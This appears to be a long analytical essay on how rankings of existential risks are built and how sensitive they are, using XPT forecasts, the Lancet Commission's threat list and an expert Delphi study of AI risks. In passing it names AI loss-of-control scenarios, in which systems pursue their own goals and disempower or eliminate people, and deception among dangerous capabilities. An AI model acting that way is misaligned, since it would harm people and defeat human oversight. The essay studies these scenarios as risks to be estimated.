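| Overall probability | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 50 million |

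C is 10,000 times less likely than D according to the models, but 50 times more likely than D after allowing for mistakes. An organiser who ranks such hazards by their model results is ranking them by the less important part of the formula. It is more honest to show these hazards as tied unless someone has also estimated how reliable the models are.

The same formula limits how far doubt can lower the estimate for a hazard at the top of a list. If Carlsmith's chain has only a 10% chance of being sound, it still contributes about 0.5%, well above the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war. Even if a reader gave Fodor's 0.0005% a 98.5% chance of being right and Carlsmith's 5% only a 1.5% chance, the combined estimate would be about 0.08%, level with nuclear war. A very low estimate for AI therefore requires great confidence in the argument behind it as well as low probabilities for the steps.

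Independent arguments can make a risk estimate more reliable, because a mistake in one need not affect the others. The main safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three: any black holes would evaporate; stable ones would probably keep an electric charge; and any that did neither would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Similarly, if astronomers' calculations of asteroid impacts were wrong, the fossil record of the genus *Homo* would still suggest a yearly extinction risk below 1 in 870,000. Asteroids' low ranking is therefore more secure than that of a new technology with an equally low calculated risk but no such record.

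## Exercises that mix judgement with models

Some organisers use models for the hazards they can model and judgement for the rest. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health did this in October 2026, when it put obesity, smoking, nuclear war and AI on one list of 17 threats. It used health records from around the world to help estimate the harm from obesity, but there were no records of an AI catastrophe or a full-scale nuclear war.

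Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, describes the commission as a three-year effort. Its co-chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre that estimates how much illness and early death each cause produces. They presented the results at the World Health Summit in Berlin.

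### How the commission measured threats

The commission considered hundreds of possible threats. According to Infosalus' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), it kept only those that endangered health most between 2025 and 2100 and that governments, funders or industry could realistically reduce.

The commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat it described a plausible best future and a plausible worst one. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* defines the measure as the difference between the two:

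avoidable burden = DALYs in the worst future − DALYs in the best future

For AI and nuclear war, the commission also considered how likely the disaster was. The table lists the avoidable burdens that Infosalus reported.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | Health model |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | Health model |
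| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | Health model |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | Harm weighted by a judged probability |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | Harm weighted by a judged probability |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | Health model |

The other eleven threats are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, alcohol, high blood pressure, natural pandemics, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing.

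The commission presented the threats as a pyramid, with AI and nuclear war in the top tier because they could cause extinction. At least three threats in the tier below have larger avoidable burdens, so the DALYs are a better guide than the tiers to where policy could save the most healthy life.

The second tier is for threats of more than a billion DALYs, about twice the toll of COVID-19. Accounts of this threshold differ. Kanem said at the launch that each threat would cause a billion DALYs in the commission's reference scenario, its middle forecast, whereas Dockrill reports a billion *avoidable* DALYs. A disease that causes five billion DALYs in every plausible future would meet Kanem's version of the threshold but not Dockrill's, because none of its burden is avoidable.

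### Judgement inside the health model

Even for the 15 modelled threats, people had to decide which futures were plausible. For climate change, the commission compared warming of about 1.8 °C with warming of 4.4 °C. If the harm grew in proportion to the warming, a worst case below about 3.2 °C would have brought the avoidable burden under a billion DALYs. The estimate also leaves out drought, displacement and damage to mental health, which the commission could not measure well, so climate change may rank low partly because much of its harm is hard to count.

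The commission also had to decide how broad each threat should be. Its entry for obesity includes poor diet and low physical activity but not high blood pressure, which has its own entry even though excess weight often causes it. If the commission had listed diet and physical activity separately, obesity would have had a smaller figure and might not have ranked first.

Low educational attainment ranks second partly because better schooling slows population growth as well as improving health, and a smaller population has fewer illnesses. Part of its 16.1 billion DALYs therefore comes from people who would never be born if schooling improved. For extinction, DALYs include the years lost by people who die in the disaster, but not the lives of later generations. Ord and others who study existential risk care most about those later lives, so they could accept every number in the table and still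 rank AI and nuclear war far above obesity.

A global total can also hide large regional differences, so a health minister in Europe or sub-Saharan Africa would need a different list. Obesity and high blood pressure have the largest avoidable burdens in Europe, according to Redacción Médica's *Obesidad e hipertensión lideran la lista de amenazas "evitables" en Europa* (2026). Sub-Saharan Africa would bear about 70% of the avoidable burden from the collapse of health aid.

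The burdens cannot be added together because the commission calculated each one separately. Suppose a patient loses 20 healthy years to a heart attack that treating either their obesity or their high blood pressure would have prevented. The 20 years count in full towards both threats, just as a pathogen made with AI counts twice under the risk-removed rule. Avoiding the three largest burdens would therefore save less than their sum of 53 billion DALYs.

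Comparing a burden with the world total is also misleading. Obesity's 23.1 billion DALYs is the gap between two extreme futures, while the commission's reference forecast of 246 billion DALYs for all disease and injury by 2100 comes from a middle one. The first figure is 9% of the second, but this is not obesity's share of future ill health.

### Why some extinction risks are missing

The commission accepted that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause human extinction, but judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament support that judgement. Infosalus reports that preventing nuclear conflict could avoid 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 DALYs per death. At that rate, the extinction of nine billion people would mean a loss of 630 billion DALYs. The superforecasters gave natural causes other than disease a 0.0043% chance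 of causing extinction by 2100, so the expected loss is about 27 million DALYs. Including natural catastrophes that each kill a tenth of humanity raises this to about 56 million, still far below a billion.

RAND, an American research organisation, covered six hazards in its 2024 assessment for the US government, including asteroids and supervolcanoes.

The commission left out mirror life for another reason: it thought it was too early to put a number on the danger. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody has made one yet. By the same arithmetic as for asteroids, a 0.16% chance of extinction by 2100 would be enough to put mirror life over the billion-DALY threshold. Leaving it off the list still has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

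AI has no historical record either, but forecasters had already published odds for it. A new technology is therefore more likely to enter such a list if someone has run a survey about it. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, adds that the commission could not yet quantify the effects of plastics, pesticides and heavy metals.

The lack of an entry for pathogens engineered without AI is more surprising. The list has an entry for natural pandemics, and its entry for malicious AI includes biological weapons made with AI. The gap matters most to someone who trusts the XPT's specialists, whose median estimates put engineered pathogens above nuclear war as a cause of extinction.

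### Old odds under a new name

The commission took its odds for AI from the XPT. Anderson reports that the commission listed the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 as 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. Cribb instead writes that the forecasters collectively put the risk at 10%. Anderson's numbers are probably right, because they match the tournament's published medians after rounding.

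The commission's "malicious AI" category is broader than its name, which suggests a person using AI to do harm. Cribb quotes a passage from the commission's report that lists loss of control as one pathway to disaster, in which AI systems develop goals of their own and disempower or eliminate people. This brings the category closer to the XPT's question, which covered extinction caused by AI in general, including by a system that acts on its own.

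Readers who take the name literally will still overestimate the danger from criminals and hostile states. If half of the superforecasters' 0.38% came from AI acting without human instructions, only 0.19% would be left for malicious use. The distinction also affects how a government should try to prevent the 10.4 billion avoidable DALYs, because laws against misuse would do little about a system that nobody had told to cause harm.

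The odds were also four years old and came from forecasters who had underestimated AI progress. Some people at AI companies now give much higher figures. Anderson cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. But the AI experts on the 2026 LEAP panel gave lower estimates than those in the XPT, so it is unclear whether newer forecasts would have raised or lowered the commission's figure.

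A fall of just over 10% in AI's avoidable burden would rank it below nuclear war. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in the XPT and 5% in LEAP. If the commission had scaled the AI burden down in the same proportion, the burden would have been about 4.3 billion DALYs, less than half the figure for nuclear war.

The commission recommended a permanent monitor to keep the list current. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of a pre-publication podcast interview with Murray, mentions a yearly review. Such a review should update the forecasts for AI and nuclear war together. If it compared 2027 forecasts for AI with 2022 forecasts for nuclear war, a change in their order might only reflect a change of panel.

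More historical evidence exists for nuclear risk than for AI risk, but not enough for a model to replace judgement. The commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. To turn the close calls into a probability of war, someone has to guess how likely each was to cause one. A 1% chance each time implies a 19% chance of at least one war over the period, while a 0.1% chance implies about 2%. According to Cribb, the commission said a nuclear war could kill anywhere from no one to all but 5,000 people, and called its conclusion about the two extinction risks "tenuous".

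### A ranking under two policies

A government's response can change a risk, so a forecast has to assume something about policy. The XPT left that assumption to each forecaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to consider two policies separately. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, ranks 24 risks from AI, such as fraud, loss of privacy and new weapons. It uses no hazard models and does not rank existential risks as such.

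The study used the Delphi method, with three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. As with the XPT's specialists, differences between the ratings of two risks may partly reflect who rated them.

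For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For example, a split of 5, 10, 30, 35 and 20 points gives an average severity of 3.55 and a 20% probability of catastrophe. The average treats the steps between levels as equal, so moving a point from severe to catastrophic harm raises it by the same amount as moving one from negligible to minor. This may be why risks with quite different chances of catastrophe have almost the same average.

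In the study, catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 times as many deaths, so the two sets of probabilities are not directly comparable.

Experts first assumed business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks. They then assumed that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce these risks. The table gives the results for the four risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, and for AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend).

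| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design. Competitive dynamics are races that lead companies or states to release unsafe systems.

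The policy assumption changed the scores by much more than the gaps between the leading risks. Under business as usual, only 0.05 points separated the first risk from the fifth, false information, which scored 3.44. When mitigations were assumed, average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk, and the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five.

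The order also changed with mitigations. Competitive dynamics had tied for the highest average under business as usual, but its chance of catastrophe fell to 7%, below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), neither of which had been among the five most severe risks. Perhaps experts thought governments could slow a race between companies more easily than they could reduce inequality.

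Saeri and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the large falls in some risks. Experts may have thought those risks were easier to reduce, they may have known of measures already under way, or risks with higher scores may have had more room to fall. The third reason cannot be the whole explanation, since the chance of catastrophe fell by 58% for competitive dynamics but by 44% for dangerous capabilities, which had started higher.

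The scenario was also vague. The researchers kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, but accepted that the experts probably imagined different policies. One expert could have pictured a binding international treaty while another, answering the same question, pictured voluntary guidelines.

The two scenarios also allow AI risks to be ranked by how much policy could reduce them, which is the Lancet Commission's measure. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities would share first place, because the chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for each. Competitive dynamics would rank below at least six other risks if the ranking were based on the danger that remained after mitigation. The first ranking is more useful for deciding where to act, and the second for preparing for what might still go wrong. Neither is enough to set a budget,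 because the study did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

The order changed again when the researchers asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. The experts may have been weighing harms that the severity scale did not measure, or naming dangers that came easily to mind.

Like the commission's DALYs, these probabilities do not add up to a total. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, that chance could be little more than 20%, the figure for the highest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the joint probability and thought the outcomes were likely to be correlated. They also called the 10% line a descriptive reference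 level and warned that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider audience, gives the line more weight and notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk-governance frameworks.

### Different errors in one list

The commission's figure for obesity could be wrong if people gain weight more slowly than expected or new drugs work better. But doctors will keep weighing patients and recording deaths, so researchers can correct the model long before 2100. Some of the model's errors would affect many threats at once. If the world's population grows more than the commission expects, the burdens of obesity, smoking and high blood pressure will probably all be larger, and their ranking may not change.

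The figure for nuclear war is harder to correct because it is an average over very different futures. Cribb reports a forecast of 81 million deaths from conventional wars by 2100, which later generations can compare with the actual number. They can't test the forecast of 133 million avoidable deaths from nuclear conflict this way, because it is compatible both with zero deaths if no nuclear war happens and with about 900 million if one kills a tenth of humanity.

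A rough calculation shows how much the judged figures can change. It uses the XPT's median forecasts for 2100 and assumes that nine billion people are alive, that any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of them, and that each death accounts for 70 DALYs.

| Expected loss by 2100 | Using superforecasters | Using specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.5 billion DALYs | 24.6 billion DALYs |
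| Nuclear war | 2.9 billion DALYs | 8.2 billion DALYs |

AI would rank above obesity and lead the commission's list with the specialists' forecasts, but would fall far below income inequality with the superforecasters'. These results are not directly comparable with the commission's, because they include harm that no policy could prevent, and 70 DALYs per death may be too many. At 50 per death, the specialists' figure for AI would be 17.5 billion, which would still put it second. By contrast, obesity would belong below AI's published 10.4 billion only if the estimate for obesity were more than twice the true value.

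The same problem can arise when every number comes from judgement. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophic harm. The experts also disagreed more about risks without precedent, such as misalignment, than about those with some record, such as cybercrime. The resulting list therefore also mixes estimates that the experts could partly base on past events with ones they could not.

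Printing a range beside each number would help, but the ranges would mean different things. A health model's range usually shows how much the result varies with its inputs, assuming the model is right. A range between two panels' estimates shows how much people disagree, and the true value may lie outside it. Even if the ranges for obesity and AI did not overlap, readers still could not be sure which belongs higher on the list.

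## Measuring how far a ranking depends on its assumptions

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs and assumptions change. Organisations that rank countries often publish one with the ranking. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), for example, includes a table on the robustness of its ranks.

There appears to be no published equivalent for a ranking of existential risks. Grilo compared four rules for combining the XPT's forecasts, and Saeri and colleagues ranked AI risks under two policies, but each changed only one kind of assumption. The data for a fuller analysis are publicly available in the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a package of data and code that contains the anonymised forecasts of every expert and superforecaster, the experts' specialties and the full text of each question.

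Some of the methods below need only the published medians and simple arithmetic. The stronger ones answer more questions but require the analyst to make further assumptions.

### Finding the point where two hazards swap

The simplest method is to change one assumption, hold the rest fixed, and look for the value at which two hazards tie. If *R*_A(*x*) and *R*_B(*x*) are the estimated risks from hazards A and B when the assumption has the value *x*, the swap point *x*\* is the solution of

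*R*_A(*x*\*) = *R*_B(*x*\*)

Consider how much weight to give specialists. For a catastrophe by 2100, the XPT's superforecasters gave medians of 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear war, while the specialists gave 12% and 8%. If the specialists get a weight of *w* and the superforecasters get the rest, the two risks in per cent are

AI: 2.13(1 − *w*) + 12*w*

Nuclear war: 4(1 − *w*) + 8*w*

These are equal when *w* is about 0.32, so a reader who gives the specialists more weight than that should put AI first. Readers only need to judge whether the specialists deserve more or less than 32%, which is much easier to argue about than an exact weight.

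A swap point can mislead because it depends on the assumptions held fixed. The calculation above used an ordinary weighted average, but with a weighted geometric mean the swap point rises to 61%. A reader who trusts both panels equally would rank AI first with the ordinary average (7.1%, against 6% for nuclear war) and nuclear war first with the geometric mean (5.7%, against 5.1% for AI).

A ranking for a date between two forecasts also depends on assumptions about how the risks grow. The superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of extinction by 2030 and AI above nuclear war by 2050, so the order must change between those dates. If the yearly risk from each hazard is constant over those 20 years, AI overtakes nuclear war within a year after the 2030 deadline. If the total risk from each grows by a constant percentage every year, AI overtakes nuclear war 13 or 14 years after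 the deadline. The superforecasters gave no forecasts for the years in between, so their answers fit both assumptions.

### Trying every combination

An analyst can run every combination of assumptions instead of choosing which ones to hold fixed. Hadshar reported medians for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians for nuclear war. Both sets cover two outcomes, three dates and two panels, which makes 12 combinations. The table divides the AI median by the nuclear war median for each combination, so AI ranks above nuclear war wherever the figure is above 1.

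| Outcome and date | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

AI leads in six combinations, nuclear war leads in five, and they tie in one. The ratio of AI's probability to nuclear war's is higher among specialists than among superforecasters in every row of the table, and higher for extinction than for catastrophe at every date. The ratio also rises with later dates, except that the specialists' ratio for extinction is lower for 2100 than for 2050.

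Adding the four rules for combining answers would enlarge the grid to 48 combinations, of which the published medians fill only a quarter. For extinction by 2100, with all participants pooled, Grilo found AI ahead under every rule. Filling the other cells requires the individual forecasts. The superforecasters' figures for catastrophe by 2050 and 2100 are worth checking early, because their ratios are close enough to 1 that using means instead of medians might reverse the order.

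The count also depends on what the analyst includes in the grid. Dropping the two rows for 2030 leaves AI ahead in six of eight combinations. *Chapter 14 Sensitivity analysis*, part of an online guide to building composite indicators, advises including an alternative only if it suits the purpose of the index. By that standard, a ranking of extinction risks for this century should use only the bottom row, where both panels put AI first.

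The outcome and the date define the question a ranking answers, so a ranking for extinction can differ from one for catastrophe without contradicting it. Different panels and rules for combining forecasts, however, produce competing answers to the same question. An analyst who reports that AI leads in "half of the combinations" has counted both kinds of variation together, which makes the ranking look less certain than it is for any reader with a particular outcome and date in mind.

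### Comparing whole orders

With more than two hazards, it helps to have a single number for how similar two rankings are. Kendall's tau, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, compares them pair by pair. If *C* pairs of hazards stand in the same order in both rankings, *D* pairs stand in opposite orders, and there are *n* hazards,

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. At 0, as many pairs agree as disagree.

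The superforecasters ranked the risks of extinction by 2030, from most to least likely, as nuclear war, non-anthropogenic causes and AI. For 2100, they ranked AI first, then nuclear war, then non-anthropogenic causes. AI moved from last to first and the other two kept their order, so one of the three pairs agrees and two disagree. Tau is therefore (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3, which means the 2030 ranking is closer to the reverse of the 2100 ranking than to the 2100 ranking itself.

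Changing the outcome from extinction to catastrophe had a smaller effect on the superforecasters' rankings for 2100, which cover five hazards, including engineered and natural pathogens. Seven of the ten pairs have the same order for both outcomes, so tau is 0.4. The 2008 Oxford survey shows a larger effect. Of the 28 pairs among its eight hazards, 13 have the same order at a million deaths as at extinction, 13 have the opposite order and two involve a tie. Tau is exactly 0, so knowing which of two hazards participants thought more likely to kill a million people doesn't help predict which they thought more likely to kill everyone.

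Tau gives every swap the same weight, wherever it occurs in the ranking. Nuclear war and AI change places at the top between the superforecasters' catastrophe and extinction lists, and natural and engineered pathogens change places lower down. The two swaps count equally, even though the catastrophe estimates for natural and engineered pathogens were only 1% and 0.8%. Readers who care mainly about which risk ranks first would have to compare the lists directly.

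A high correlation can also hide changes that matter. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) ranks countries and other jurisdictions by how well prepared they are for the possibility that AI becomes sentient, and sorts them into tiers. Under an extreme change to the weights of its categories, the new order still had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the old one, but ten jurisdictions moved to a different tier. (The index used another measure of rank correlation, which also has a maximum of 1.)

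### Treating assumptions as random

A grid gives every combination of assumptions equal weight, however implausible. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed a more flexible approach for composite indicators, which combine many statistics into one score per country. The analyst treats each uncertain choice as a random variable, draws a value for each, calculates the ranking, and repeats the draws and calculation thousands of times.

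The results give a rank probability for each hazard, which is the share of draws in which it takes a given place:

*P*(hazard *i* has rank *r*) = draws in which *i* has rank *r* / all draws

The analyst can also calculate the average shift in rank, which measures how far the hazards move from their places in a reference ranking. If hazard *i* has rank *rᵢ* in a draw and rank *qᵢ* in the reference ranking, the shift for that draw is

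*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*rᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

and the analyst averages *S* over all the draws. Between the superforecasters' catastrophe and extinction lists for 2100, natural pathogens move two places and the other four hazards move one each, so the average shift is 1.2 places.

To apply the method to the earlier example about trusting specialists, suppose the analyst wants to rank AI and nuclear war by the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The analyst has no idea how much weight specialists deserve, so every value of *w* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each draw is also equally likely to use the ordinary average or the geometric mean. AI ranks first whenever *w* is above the swap point, which happens in 68% of draws with the ordinary average and 39% with the geometric mean. Overall, AI's probability of ranking first is about 54%.

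That is close to even, and the analyst will want to know which choice is responsible. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variation in a result among the assumptions that cause it. Let *Y* be 1 if AI ranks first and 0 if it doesn't. The first-order index for an assumption *Xᵢ* is

*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*)

To calculate the numerator, the analyst fixes *Xᵢ* at one value, averages *Y* over all the other assumptions, repeats this for every value of *Xᵢ*, and takes the variance of these averages. The averaging rule gives two averages, 0.68 and 0.39, with a variance of 0.021. The total variance of *Y* is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.249, so the rule's index is about 8%. The same calculation for the specialists' weight gives 71%.

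The remaining 21% is an interaction, meaning variation that neither assumption produces alone. It arises because the averaging rule changes which risk ranks first only when the weight is between 32% and 61%. Below that range nuclear war ranks first under either rule, and above it AI does. An assumption's total index is its first-order index plus its interactions. For the averaging rule, this is 8% plus 21%, or 29%, so an analyst who looked only at the first-order index might dismiss the rule as unimportant.

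For this ranking, better evidence on how far to trust specialists would help more than further argument about averages. Sobol indices are useful mainly for directing research in this way. They don't show which hazard an assumption moves up the ranking, and the standard version requires the assumptions to be independent. An analyst who thinks specialists deserve more weight on some outcomes than others would need a more complicated version.

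Other rankings are sensitive to different assumptions. In the sensitivity analysis of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, replacing ordinary averages with geometric ones had the largest effect. Changing the weights also had a large effect, but changing how the index rescaled its statistics had little. Geometric averages changed the ranking most when combined with equal weights, which is another interaction. They had such a large effect because the index's survey data contain many zeros, which create the same difficulty as the XPT forecasts of exactly zero.

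### Confidence sets for ranks

The analysis so far has treated the medians as exact, but each comes from a limited number of people, and a different sample from the same profession would have given somewhat different numbers.

Readers often judge this kind of uncertainty by looking at the error bars on two estimates and checking whether they overlap. That test is unreliable. Suppose two independent estimates each have a standard error of *s*, the typical size of their sampling error. Their 95% bars stretch about 2*s* either way, so they overlap if the estimates are less than 4*s* apart. But the order depends on the difference between the estimates, whose standard error is

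√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*ρs*₁*s*₂)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two sampling errors. For independent estimates this is 1.4*s*, so a gap of 2.8*s* is enough to establish the order even though the bars overlap. If the same people rated both hazards, pessimists probably pushed up both estimates together. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 2*s* is enough.

Comparing more hazards raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't there. Five hazards make ten pairs. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false finding, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 40%.

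*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that deals with both problems. It illustrates the method by ranking five areas of the United States on a measure of how well children from poor families do as adults.

| Area | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence set for its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
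| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

To find the possible ranks for Trenton, they calculate the difference between Trenton and each of the other four areas, with intervals wide enough that all four are correct together with 95% confidence. Linton is clearly above Trenton and Albany is clearly below it, while the intervals for Gordon and Jordan include zero. If *b* areas are clearly better and *w* areas are clearly worse, the confidence set for the rank among *n* areas is

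{*b* + 1, …, *n* − *w*}

For Trenton that gives {2, 3, 4}. This is a marginal confidence set, which covers the rank of a single area. A simultaneous set covers the ranks of all the areas at once and is at least as wide, though in this example the two are the same. Mogstad and colleagues also construct a set of all the areas that could belong in the top places. Only Linton could be first, but four of the five areas could be in the top two.

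That last kind of set would suit a government that wants to focus on the two or three greatest threats. The government might learn that five hazards could belong in the top three, and that it has no statistical grounds for leaving out the fourth and fifth.

Ignoring the uncertainty in a ranking can affect real decisions. In an experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county, researchers helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods whose estimated economic mobility was in the top third. Mogstad and colleagues showed that a neighbourhood's place in that group might reflect only statistical noise. Rankings of countries by school test results were more reliable, especially at the top and bottom.

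*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides free software for these calculations. An older approach, used by the organisers of the international school tests, is to resample the data many times and record the range of ranks each item takes. This works badly when several items have nearly equal values. Mogstad and colleagues proved that with more than two items, the ranges can contain the true ranks less often than the stated confidence level.

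Small panels would make many of the sets wide for existential risks. Thirteen nuclear specialists answered the XPT's question on extinction. If we assume nothing about how their answers are distributed, a 95% interval for the median has to run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. For the seven biorisk experts who gave figures for engineered pathogens, it has to run from the lowest answer to the highest.

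Large panels have narrow sets of possible ranks, but like the XPT's confidence intervals, these sets cover only sampling error. Surveying every superforecaster in the world would give each hazard a single certain rank, but that rank would still be wrong if superforecasters as a group misjudge AI.

### AI and nuclear war worked through

Grilo's figures for all XPT participants let us estimate how often AI would rank above nuclear war if the ranking used individual forecasters' estimates instead of the group median. The calculation takes four steps.

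1. Take the gap between the medians. The median yearly extinction risk was 0.0129% for AI and 0.00128% for nuclear war, so the AI figure is about ten times as high. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.31. Logarithms are convenient because forecasters disagree by factors, and logarithms turn factors into distances.
2. Measure the spread. For AI, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th, and for nuclear war it was 5,760 times the 5th. In a bell curve, those percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart. If the logarithms of the forecasts follow a bell curve, which makes the forecasts themselves lognormal, the standard deviations are ln(489,000)/3.29 = 3.98 for AI and ln(5,760)/3.29 = 2.63 for nuclear war.
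3. Find the spread of the difference. For independent draws it is √(3.98² + 2.63²) = 4.77.
4. Compare the gap with that spread. The gap is 2.31/4.77 = 0.48 standard deviations, and a bell curve has 69% of its area on the AI side of a tie.

If one randomly chosen forecaster estimates the risk from AI and another estimates the risk from nuclear war, the estimate for AI will be higher about 69% of the time. Individual forecasts for AI often differ from one another by factors of thousands, so even with a tenfold lead in the medians, it is far from certain that the AI estimate will be the higher of the two.

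Independent draws are unrealistic if the same person estimates both risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' forecasts for different risks were highly correlated. If the logarithms of the two estimates have correlation *ρ*, the spread of their difference becomes √(3.98² + 2.63² − 2*ρ* × 3.98 × 2.63).

| Correlation | Spread of the difference | Share of draws with AI above nuclear war |
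|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.77 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3.51 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 2.45 | 83% |

A higher correlation helps AI because general pessimism or optimism then affects both estimates, and less of it is left to reverse the order.

The lognormal curve fits the AI forecasts poorly. It implies a mean yearly risk of about 36%, while the actual mean was 0.12%. The forecasts extend much further below the median than above it, with the 5th percentile about 11,000 times lower than the median and the 95th only 46 times higher. Joining two half bell curves at the median, each with a width fitted to its side, reproduces all three percentiles. With this curve and independent draws, AI ranks above nuclear war about 65% of the time instead of 69%, so the poor fit affects the ranking less than it affects the mean.

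The same method can include a third hazard, non-anthropogenic causes such as asteroids, which had a median 1/200 of the median for AI and a log standard deviation of 3.38. With lognormal curves and independent draws, AI ranks first about 64% of the time, nuclear war 27% and non-anthropogenic causes 8%. The 8% seems too high. It arises because independent draws can pair one person's very high estimate for non-anthropogenic causes with other people's very low estimates for AI and nuclear war. A positive correlation between estimates for different hazards would reduce it.

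All of these percentages describe disagreement among forecasters, not uncertainty about the truth. Reading the 69% as the probability that AI is the greater danger requires assuming that a randomly chosen forecaster is right about each hazard, and nothing supports that assumption. If most participants shared a mistaken belief about how AI would develop, the true probability could be much higher or lower than 69%.

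A confidence set would give a very different impression of the same data because it concerns the medians, each based on estimates from more than 150 people. On the lognormal assumption, the gap between the two medians is almost five times its standard error, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain AI's lead. AI clearly ranks first by the group's medians, but a random pair of members would rank it first about two times in three. A published ranking could truthfully include either figure, so readers need to know which one it gives.

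The individual forecasts also allow a better calculation, which is to count how many participants gave AI a higher probability of causing extinction than nuclear war. This would not require assuming bell curves or guessing the correlation, and it would show whether experts and superforecasters differ. Forecasters who gave zero for both hazards would count as ties.

### Where the methods stop

Every result above depends on the range of assumptions the analyst allows. When *The Sentience Readiness Index* varied its two largest weights by only five percentage points, at most two jurisdictions changed tier, compared with ten under the extreme weights. For the ranking of AI and nuclear war by probability of catastrophe, narrowing the range can change which assumption matters most. If the analyst in the earlier example believed that specialists deserve between 40% and 60% of the weight, instead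 of anything from 0 to 100%, the choice of averaging rule would decide the order in every draw. Its Sobol index would rise from 8% to 100%, and the index for the specialists' weight would fall from 71% to zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' short-run records were unrelated to their beliefs about existential risk, so analysts can't use those records to decide how much weight each side deserves and narrow the range. Widening the range also has limits. *Chapter 14 Sensitivity analysis* points out that nobody can test every uncertainty in a model, so an analysis gives only a lower bound on how uncertain the result is. A ranking that holds under every assumption tested could still change under others.

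An error that inflates every estimate by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the probabilities wrong. If the superforecasters' estimates were all ten times too high, their 0.38% for extinction by AI should have been 0.038%, and a government that acts only on risks above 0.1% would have spent money on a risk below its threshold. A sensitivity analysis of the ranking can't reveal such an error.

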